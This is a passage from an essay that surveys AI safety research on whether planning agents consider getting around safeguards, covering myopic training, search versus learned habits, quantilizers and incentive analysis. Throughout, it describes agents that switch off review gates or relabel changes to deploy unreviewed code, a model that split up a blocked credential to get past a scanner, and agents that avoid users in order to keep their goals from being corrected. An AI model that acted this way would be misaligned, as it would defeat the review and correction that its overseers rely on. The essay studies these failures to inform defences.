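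Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can detect single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This is reasonable when the steps are things like "log in" or "deploy". But an agent that can run any program it writes could log in, switch off the gate and deploy in one step, so the overseer would have to read the program or require the agent to work in smaller steps. They admit that a safe step might have to be very short for a system far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how short.

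Short-sighted choices can also add up to a long plan by accident. An agent that looks M steps ahead can carry out a hack longer than M steps if the early steps happen to be rewarded for some other reason. For example, the agent might log in as an administrator for an unrelated job and then notice the gate switch. Farquhar and colleagues also give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always bring a higher reward, and they could not prove that a limit of M steps rules out any particular class of hacks.

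Proponents of a limited planning horizon consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than a search for hacks, and expect them to be rare because long hacks that look good are hard to find. That is plausible for any single task, but small chances add up over many steps, as they do when a shield limits the risk of each action separately.

Limiting the horizon in reinforcement learning doesn't remove long-term aims that an agent may have acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks for reasons of its own.

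### Approving a step without seeing its purpose

An overseer who checks one action at a time may approve a step that makes a bypass possible. Suppose the agent says it needs administrator rights to read the error logs. The overseer thinks this will speed up the review and now expects 8 points after a login. Logging in is then worth −1 + 8 = 7, so training favors it over submitting.

However, one mistaken approval isn't enough for the agent to bypass the gate. Once it has logged in, the agent still has to choose between submitting for review, worth 6, and switching off the gate, which is worth only −1 + 6 = 5 if the overseer again expects the change to need review. Training favors a step only if it pays off immediately or the overseer approves it, so a long bypass needs a series of mistaken approvals. Training also gives the agent no credit for asking for rights now in order to use them later.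 This is an advantage over ordinary training, in which a single reward at the end can reinforce every step that led to it.

The advantage is smaller if the overseer's mistakes are related. An agent that has learned which explanations earn approval could use the same kind of explanation at each step. Farquhar and colleagues mention that letting the agent explain its actions before the overseer judges them makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

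Overseers can also lose track of a step's purpose when they rely on better forecasters. An overseer in the loan task might set up a prediction market on how well each summary will work. Traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without anyone telling the overseer why, and the overseer would then reward the hack. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. At the safest end, overseers approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. This severely restricts the agent, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. At the least safe end, the overseer lets the whole task run and rewards each step by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

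### The growth of task length

Developers want agents that can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, a California organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. In MONA, "horizon" instead means how far ahead an agent's training counts rewards.

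*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the time horizon measure in 2025 and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using.

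Recent estimates of AI time horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

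METR released another update in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Success rates on ordinary work are also lower than METR's figures might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of internal research tasks that take people two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

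Even so, agents can do much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, and a planner limited to a few steps could not do this work. Long tasks don't require training with a long horizon, since a MONA overseer can supply the foresight for each step. But the overseer then has to make 500 good forecasts for a 500-step task, while ordinary training may need only one automatic check at the end. If the forecasts are poor, developers will be tempted to lengthen the horizon, as the noisy version of Camera Dropbox required. The extra forecasting matters less for work that has no easy final check, such as choosing a research direction, because someone has to judge its quality anyway.

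Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch. But they warned that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a code scanner might learn to compress malicious code to get it past the scanner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work autonomously for very long periods got past safeguards, in one case by splitting up a credential that a scanner had blocked. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behavior acceptable for longer.

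OpenAI concludes that checking individual actions is no longer enough, because each one can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. The weakness OpenAI describes is a problem for an overseer who judges single steps, but it doesn't refute MONA, which is meant to keep training from rewarding such sequences. Developers could use both, as long as they didn't reward every step based on the monitor's verdict on the whole run, which would give the agent a reason to plan its early steps around the monitor.

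## The case that learned habits and values decide which plans are proposed

Engineers can limit a planner with masks, shields and short horizons. Some researchers think a capable system is limited far more by what it has learned, because it never looks at most of the plans open to it. An experienced programmer with a change to release thinks of submitting it for review, and perhaps of asking a colleague to hurry, without first considering and rejecting every other command she could type. If capable planners work like this, the argument from thorough search applies to a kind of planner that people are unlikely to build.

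### Explicit search and amortized policies

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts two ways of choosing an action. In explicit search, which Millidge calls direct optimization, the system builds a tree of possible moves for its current situation and picks the best one it finds. With an amortized policy, most of the computation happens earlier, when training fits a function, usually a neural network, to many situations and good responses. The system then runs the function once to get each new response, so the computation used in training is spread over all the later decisions. Agent A, which scores all 84 plans in the software example, uses explicit search. The Pong program that only repeats whatever won last time has an amortized policy.

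With enough computing power, an explicit searcher finds the best plan there is, even if the plan is unlike anything it has done before. More computing power only makes an amortized policy a more accurate summary of its training data. Millidge argues that if bypasses are rare in that data, more computing power should make the policy safer, and the main danger is that it responds wrongly to situations the data didn't cover.

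An amortized policy is also less capable in some ways. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas a learned policy needs millions of games. A policy is also unlikely to solve problems far beyond those in its data. In Millidge's example, a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 would produce what people today imagine such a book might contain.

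The safety argument depends heavily on what is in the data. In reinforcement learning, the data comes from the agent's own attempts, so a way around a safeguard that was rewarded during training can become a habit. Millidge therefore thinks developers of amortized agents need to design the dataset as carefully as the reward. He expects capable systems to be mostly amortized with some explicit search, but he is very unsure.

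### How AlphaZero decides where to look

AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines the two. Its neural network is an amortized policy. For any position s, it gives each legal move a a prior probability P(s, a), and it estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then runs many simulated lines of play. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

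Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s, a) is how often the search has already tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves, and Q(s, a) is the average result so far. The factor c grows slowly with N(s). The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. As *Chess AI* (2021) explains, the program finally plays the move that it has tried most often.

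A move that the search has never tried has no results to average. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, count such a move as a loss, with a Q of −1, so only its prior can bring it into the search. Suppose that one familiar move has all the rest of the prior probability and keeps returning a value of 0.5. With the constants that Czech and colleagues use, the search first tries the unfamiliar move after roughly this many simulations:

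| Prior of the unfamiliar move | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 3,400 |
| 0.001 | 116,000 |
| 0.000001 | 9.3 billion |

If the prior is exactly zero, the search never tries the move at all.

Suppose the unfamiliar move is really worth 0.9, and its prior is 0.001. Once the search has tried it, the move gets nearly all the simulations that follow. But the familiar move is already 116,000 tries ahead, so the program needs about 116,000 more simulations before it plays the better one. A low prior therefore delays a plan without ruling it out. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows more generally that AlphaZero's search approximates a compromise between choosing high-valued moves and staying close to the prior, and that the prior has less influence as the number of simulations grows.

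Strong programs miss good moves for this reason. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, lost the fourth of its five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee's move 78 was so unlike the positions AlphaGo had learned from that its search missed the move's importance, and AlphaGo played poorly for the next several moves. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. Simple binary arithmetic gives the winning moves, but on large boards the network often gave the search no useful guidance, and the program could overlook winning moves.

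These failures are evidence against the claim that a strong planner finds whatever works. But the programs missed those moves because they had learned too little about them. A review gate's switch is much easier to understand than move 78, so an agent that leaves it alone must have learned to do so.

Engineers also regard such gaps as faults. Czech and colleagues had their program make some of its search choices at random so that it would not get stuck on familiar moves, and they found that their changes made it stronger. Developers who want better plans therefore have a reason to weaken the influence of the prior, even though the random exploration that can find a brilliant sacrifice can also find the gate switch.

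What the search finds also changes the habits. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that training adjusts the network's priors to match how often the search tried each move. If a deployment agent learned this way and its search found the gate switch once, its later searches could start with a higher prior on that switch.

Engineers could try to use the same process to teach good habits. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers steered the search towards forced defensive moves while a program learned Go and Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. After they removed the guidance, the program made the necessary defense 26.3% of the time in Gomoku and 33.8% of the time in Go, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% when it had trained without guidance. Gently favoring the defensive moves taught the habit as well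 as forbidding all the others did. But when the researchers turned the guidance back on, the program defended nearly 100% of the time. If this holds for other behavior, an agent that trains behind an action mask will learn only part of the habit, and engineers should leave the mask on.

### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that an agent's goal determines whether it looks for dangerous plans. He discusses agents whose main aim is a high score from a grader, meaning any procedure that rates plans, such as a prediction of what an overseer would approve or a formula for expected results. Such an agent gains from any plan that the grader overrates, so it has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

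Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. While he is young, this looks just like real diligence. As he grows cleverer, he learns more about how she judges. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans slightly higher if they keep the boy near him. If the boy became vastly more intelligent, he could find an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan the highest rating.

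In the other version, the boy cares about working hard. One morning his friends are talking about a video game outside school, and he predicts that the conversation will distract him in math class. Because he wants to work hard, he looks for the cause of the distraction and a way to remove it. He asks one friend about a homework problem and walks off. This is the only plan he thinks of, and he thinks of it because he values working hard. He has no reason to wonder which plans would trick him into believing that he had worked hard.

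Turner thinks rating plans can be sensible, as when someone thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He objects when a high rating is the agent's only aim, or when the agent compares every possible plan.

When a planner compares plans, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose the plans are equally good, and a grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the grader overrates the winner by 0.85 points among three plans, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million. Ordinary errors of this kind grow slowly with the number of plans and would rarely cause a disaster.

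Turner is more worried about rare plans that break the grader completely. If one plan in a million does this, an agent that compares three random plans has about a 0.0003% chance of finding one, while an agent that compares a million has a 63% chance. An agent that deliberately looks for high ratings could find one much sooner. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and he concludes that designers should stop trying to build one. He also thinks an agent that can choose what to think about would avoid searching for plans that fool its own judgment, since those plans wouldn't get it what it wants.

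### Who decides what counts as an error

Byrnes, who had argued against Soares that a desire for honesty could last, thought Turner's real target was simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader could also consider, for instance, whether a plan seems underhanded. After further discussion, Turner attributed this part of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He explained that he objected to agents that care only about a grader's output, not to every agent that includes a grader.

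Byrnes's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, and the AI comes to value diamonds, though its concept of a diamond may differ slightly from hers. If it fills a warehouse with something that only it would classify as diamonds, she will think it has exploited a loophole, but by its own concept it has found a clever way to make diamonds. In Byrnes's view, the conflict between programmer and AI remains, and Turner overlooks it only because his analysis leaves out the programmer.

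Turner responded to similar criticism by arguing that values don't have to be perfect. An agent that lost its habit of adjusting plans to yield a few more diamonds would still make diamonds. He accepted that an agent acting on its values can make bad mistakes. A reader suggested that the diligent boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. Turner agreed that the boy might, but pointed out that the boy wouldn't be looking for a mistake to make.

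Another critic answered that the AI is likely to learn a wrong value, rather than fail to learn one. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the AI for them, it will learn to value pictures and use all its intelligence to produce them. Similarly, the deployment agent might learn to care whether the record is marked "reviewed" rather than whether someone has looked at the change. Editing the record would then be an obvious plan, and the agent could propose it without searching through a million others or looking for flaws in its own values.

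The same critic pointed out that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because its safety depends on how those few are selected from a huge number. This seems right, and it shifts the question from how many plans the agent considers to how training shapes which ones it proposes.

Two other readers discussed a planner much like AlphaZero, in which a search uses a learned estimate of value. The first expected the search to find whatever the estimate overrates, especially in situations that differ from training. He noted that when people correct a mistaken rating, the correction may change only the estimate, without penalizing the habit of trying odd tricks that led the agent to the mistake. The second replied that habits of making real diamonds keep earning rewards, so they should gradually displace the habit of trying tricks. He granted that an agent could direct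 its search at the flaws in its values, but saw no reason to assume it would. Neither had experiments to support his prediction.

Turner also acknowledges that an agent with several values can describe a plan that serves one value in terms that appeal to another, as when someone who wants a golden laptop tells himself that buying it will help the economy. An agent that wants to release its change and also respects review might tell itself that relabeling the change is "correcting the paperwork". Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to overcome this problem, but that gives little reassurance about less intelligent ones.

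### How much protection a low probability gives

Even if good habits make a bypass unlikely to come up, a system may get many chances to think of it. If a plan has probability p on each independent draw, its chance of coming up at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability per draw | 10 draws | 1,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1% | almost 100% |
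| 0.00000001 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |

If an agent draws a hundred times as many plans, developers have to make the bypass a hundred times rarer to keep the risk at 1%. The draws also add up across tasks. An agent that draws ten plans per task will have drawn a million after 100,000 tasks.

Real draws are seldom independent. If an agent has a settled habit of submitting changes for review, a thousand draws may produce a thousand versions of the same plan, in which case the table overstates the risk. But if the reviewers have been away for a week and every ordinary plan has failed, a bypass may become far more likely than it was in testing. Developers would have to measure the probability of a bypass in such situations as well as normal ones.

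These figures apply only to the proposal step. To use a bypass, the agent must also prefer it, and an agent that values review would reject it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design she called a quantilizer, which chooses good plans without giving a rare one so much influence. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to its base probability.

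If D(a) is the base probability of action a, a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

D(a) / q.

Suppose the base distribution gives the gate bypass a probability of 0.001, and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. It then chooses the bypass at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 10% of the time. If the bypass scores highest, an agent that draws a thousand plans from the same distribution and takes the best will choose the bypass 63% of the time. An agent that draws a hundred will choose it 9.5% of the time, close to the quantilizer's limit.

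The same bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. Suppose each action does some hidden amount of harm, which is never negative. Since the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of acting from the base distribution. For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee of this kind, and *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a method makes some action much more likely than it is under the base distribution, all the hidden harm might lie in that action.

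How well the quantilizer limits the bypass depends on the base distribution. Suppose the engineers copy a team that switches off the gate in 1% of releases. Those releases lose the fewest points, so they could make up the entire top 1%, and the quantilizer would then switch off the gate every time. The engineers would have to pick from a larger share of the distribution or remove the bypasses from it first.

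Making repeated choices also weakens a quantilizer's protection, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a bypass takes three steps (logging in, switching off the gate and deploying), and people take each step 1% of the time, independently. The whole plan then has a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of whole plans will pick it at most once in 10,000 times. If it chooses each step separately from the top 1%, the limit for each step is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, which gives no protection.

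Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. An ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they did better by the true measure than an agent that maximized the stated reward.

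The quantilizers compared less well with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. The quantilizer that used the top 1% did much better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. Even there, the guarantee didn't strictly cover the quantilizers, because they had only a sample of demonstrations to learn from and copied them imperfectly. Carey also proves that if an action's hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. Quantilizers are therefore most useful when doing slightly better than people is enough.

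### Search inside learned networks

The contrast between habits and search would be less useful if learned networks did their own searching. Millidge thought this was possible but difficult, because a network has a fixed number of layers and can't loop back to explore another branch. Readers of the essay thought Millidge was too confident about what a search requires.

The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's design. Its network is strong even without search, with ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the chess site Lichess. As Sandmann and colleagues recount, Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network looks ahead. In puzzles with one clearly winning line, they replaced the network's internal data for one square at a time with data from a slightly different position. The network's first move was unusually sensitive to changes at the squares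 where later moves would land. The researchers could also identify the third move of the line from the network's internal activity before it had made the first.

Sandmann and colleagues then read out the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favored safe play. When they steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

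Here a learned habit decided which move the network played, but it didn't keep the alternative from arising inside the network. It worked more like agent A's filter than agent B's short list of actions. If an agent's reluctance to bypass review works the same way, the bypass could be present inside the network even though the agent never mentions it, and further training that weakened the reluctance could make it appear in the agent's output. But an intermediate layer's preference for a move is weaker evidence than a record of plans the network compared, and looking a few moves ahead in chess is far more limited than searching through a million plans.

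Researchers have found similar signs elsewhere. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that found planning inside networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose possible rhymes for the end of a line of verse before writing the line. When the researchers suppressed one rhyme inside the model, it wrote a line that led to a different one. The model was planning towards a final word, but its learned associations had supplied the few words it could choose from.

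A language model can also search outside its network by writing down an idea and reading it back. Millidge regarded chain-of-thought prompting as a basic form of explicit search, and thought that search might become more powerful this way than within a single pass through the network. A model that compares a thousand ideas in its chain of thought has many more chances to come up with an unlikely way around a safeguard than a model that acts on its first idea.

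## Whether an agent must model its safeguards in order to respect them

An agent can't plan to switch off a safeguard that is missing from its model of the world, but it might disable that safeguard by accident. For example, a deployment agent that doesn't know about a safety gate might delete an old settings file to free disk space, and the gate might need that file to start. An agent that knows what the file is for can avoid this mistake, but it could also use that knowledge to disable the gate deliberately.

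An agent can be unsafe whether it models its safeguards or ignores them. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that understands how being switched off would affect its goals will resist by default. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a 2016 analysis of self-modifying agents, in which an agent that ignored the effects of rewriting itself might do so out of indifference.

If a capable agent has to know its safeguards, engineers can't stop it from representing a safeguard or a violation of it, which are the two weakest senses of considering circumvention. Engineers might still be able to stop it from proposing a violation.

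### Keeping the off-switch out of the model

Yudkowsky doubts that engineers can keep an agent ignorant of its off-switch. According to Arbital, the best explanation of the world includes the switch, so an agent that searches for good explanations will tend to find it. Even if the agent does not model the switch directly, its other models may reflect the switch and may then influence its plans.

Suppose engineers delete the gate from the deployment agent's model and let the agent learn from 100 past attempts to deploy unreviewed changes. Ninety failed because the gate was on, and ten succeeded because it was off for maintenance. Without the gate, the model can only give every attempt a 10% chance of success. If the agent adds a variable that is "off" whenever a maintenance notice is up, it predicts all 100 outcomes correctly. Whatever it is called, this variable has the same role in the model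 as the gate did, and an agent looking for ways to make deployments succeed has a reason to change it.

It is hard to keep an agent from considering one fact because facts are connected. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how to build an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of one basement. He expects simple attempts to produce something that plays the role of a model of the basement without technically being one. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime might have to ignore the fact that its digits add up to 9, and might have trouble when asked for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1).

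Yudkowsky concedes that engineers may not need to keep an agent completely ignorant of its safeguards. A program that only sorts files on an isolated machine may never come across evidence of its off-switch. The argument that an agent will learn about its safeguards is much stronger for a language model, because its training text discusses off-switches and review gates at length.

### What a general agent has to know

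Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. They consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. For each sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

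√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and infers from its choice which one the agent is more likely to achieve. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the largest possible error is about 0.1 for an agent that can manage 51 sub-goals and about 0.01 for one that can manage 5,001. More capable agents therefore need more accurate knowledge.

The theorem allows for an agent that doesn't know about rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the error can be nearly seven times as large as P, so the agent may not need to know that the event is possible. Someone pressing a rarely used off-switch could be such an event. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing about these probabilities from the choices of an agent with purely immediate goals, so such an agent may not need a model at all.

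The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and can reach any state from any other. A review gate can meet the second condition, because someone can switch it back on, but a permanent shutdown can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents.

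A more important limit is the range of goals the theorem assumes an agent can achieve. An agent that can achieve all of them can also switch off the gate when asked, so we would expect it to know what the switch does. An agent that is good only at releasing reviewed changes may not need this knowledge. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a useful world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. Still, engineers who build a general agent should assume that it knows about its safeguards or will soon learn about them.

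### Knowing, recognizing and searching

An agent can know how a violation works without looking for one, just as a bank teller can know that the alarm fails in a power cut without thinking about how to cause one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns information that an agent's behavior reveals, and an agent can have this information without comparing any plans. Knowledge does make a search shorter, though, because an agent that knows the gate has a switch needs to look only two actions ahead to find a bypass.

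An agent can also recognize a forbidden plan far more easily than it can find one. Finding one can mean searching through millions of six-step plans, but to check a single plan, the agent only has to predict the results of six actions and see whether an unreviewed change goes live. Checking plans this way helps the agent avoid accidental violations. The agent that wants to free disk space can propose deleting the old settings file, predict that the gate will fail, and drop the idea. It has then represented a violation and evaluated a plan that leads to one without searching for a bypass.

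An agent can check whether a plan would bypass a safeguard only if its model covers the relevant effects. If the agent keeps altering a rejected plan until the check accepts it, it is searching for the check's mistakes, even if the original plan wasn't meant to get around the safeguard. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the agent abandon rejected plans rather than repair them, but it will then lose some harmless plans.

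The designer can also do the modeling beforehand, as with a shield, and give the agent only a list of permitted actions. The agent can then avoid violations the designer foresaw without knowing about the gate. It may still learn about the gate, since "deploy" appears on its list only after a review, but the list gives it no way to use that knowledge.

### Control incentives

Agents that plan over the open internet can't rely on such a list. For them, engineers could accept that the agent knows about the gate and try to ensure that it has nothing to gain from changing it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this idea precise with causal influence diagrams. A diagram contains the agent's decision, the facts that matter and the agent's utility, which is the quantity it maximizes. An arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A simplified diagram for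 the review gate has three arrows:

```
Action → Gate → Utility
Action → Utility
```

The direct arrow from action to utility covers everything else the action does, such as costing points or getting the change reviewed.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it would matter to the agent's utility how its action affected X, with all the action's other effects unchanged. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy

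E[U with X as it would be under action d] ≠ E[U]

for some action d, given what the agent observes when it decides. In the original software example, switching off the gate and deploying is worth 9 points. Now keep that plan, but suppose that the gate stays as it would have been if the agent had submitted the change for review. The gate remains on, the deployment fails, and the plan is worth −1. The two values differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the gate.

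Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. Designers can therefore rule out an incentive without knowing any probabilities or rewards. Even when such a path exists, there may be no incentive. For instance, if the reviewed plan were the best available, the change would go live whether the gate was on or off, so the agent would have no incentive to control the gate.

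*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects these incentives with intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome. But a diagram shows only which outcomes are useful to an agent, not whether the agent has thought about them.

### Scoring plans with the safeguard held fixed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by cutting the path in the model that the agent uses to score its plans. Let Z(a) be the state of the safeguard after action a. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximize the expected value of U(a, Z(a)). With a path-specific objective, it maximizes the expected value of

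U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action that designers choose in advance. The agent's own action can't change Z(ā), so no plan scores better by changing the safeguard.

Let the default be to submit the change for review, which leaves the gate on and the label alone. The best plan by each route then has these scores:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Gate held fixed | Gate and label held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
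| Submit for review, then deploy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Relabel as exempt, then deploy | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Switch off the gate, then deploy | 9 | −1 | −1 |

With both variables held fixed, the agent chooses review even when the reviewers are busy and the reviewed plan is worth only 2, because neither bypass earns the 10 points for a live change. Agent C, which compared review with a penalized bypass, stops choosing review in that case. Engineers also don't have to choose the size of a penalty.

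The agent keeps its knowledge throughout, so if someone asks what would happen with the gate off, it can answer correctly from its ordinary model. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman explicitly separates the ordinary model from the one used for planning. His agent finds the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then takes that action in the real world. He uses this design to build an emergency stop button.

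Holtman gives another example, in which a recommendation system suggests five posts in a row and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post. Anyone who clicks on the first panda post becomes so interested in pandas that they click on all the others. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the system scores its choices as if the user's opinions would not change, the panda posts are worth only 0.66 clicks, and it chooses cats. The system can know how people become fond of pandas, but making them fond of pandas doesn't raise its score.

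The change directly affects how the agent scores plans, and only indirectly which plans it generates. An agent that generates every plan will still generate the one that switches off the gate, but will score it −1. A search guided by scores would be much less likely to explore bypasses, and branch-and-bound could discard them in large groups.

### Agents that could change their own rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of analysis to an agent that can alter its own reward function. In its example, the user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The user corrects the mistake when the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares.

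Everitt and colleagues compare a standard agent with two that judge future results by their current reward function. One of the two considers how a new reward function would change its later actions. The other ignores this and plans as if its reward function will stay the same.

| Agent | Treatment of the reward function | Collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes it to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
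| Plans for changes to its goal | Avoids the user to preserve it | Rocks |
| Ignores changes to its goal | Leaves it alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

The second agent shows that using the current reward function is not enough to keep an agent open to correction. It foresees that the user will give it a new goal, which would make its later actions score worse under its current goal. The third agent doesn't consider this, so it has no reason to avoid the user.

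Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested a similar design in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a small world where the agent could rewrite its reward by pushing words around. A standard learning agent soon discovered that tampering increased its reward. The agent that used its current reward function did not tamper, although it could push the words just as easily.

### Wrong diagrams and misleading evidence

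A proof from a diagram applies only if the diagram is right. In the middle column of scores for the review gate, designers hold the gate fixed but forget the label, and the agent relabels the change, as it did when engineers penalized only the gate switch. Designers often know some of the arrows because they built the system, but Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide how to divide a real environment into variables. They also show that, beyond a single step, designers generally can't learn the effects the method needs from experiments alone, so they have to use simulations or make further assumptions.

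The analysis of reward tampering needs similar assumptions. One is that changes to the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can read the reward function, because the agent may then want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Even with the right variables, an agent can learn the wrong explanation for its success. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, imagine an AI that chooses opponents for new players of a game to sell weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. Players who lose to someone with the mace come to overrate it and also learn to fight with one. The designers tell the AI to predict sales as if players' opinions of the weapons hadn't changed. But in the AI's data, opinions and skills always change together. If the AI attributes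 the sales to skills, it will still predict that showing players the mace sells more maces, so it will keep manipulating them.

The deployment agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the gate's log goes blank whenever the gate is off. If the agent learns that unreviewed changes go live when the log is blank, holding the gate fixed no longer helps, and switching it off is worth 9 again. Holtman responds to Armstrong and Gorman by adding the second variable to the diagram and holding it fixed too. He notes that if designers keep doing this, they gradually take away the AI's ability to increase sales.

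### Indifference to accidental damage

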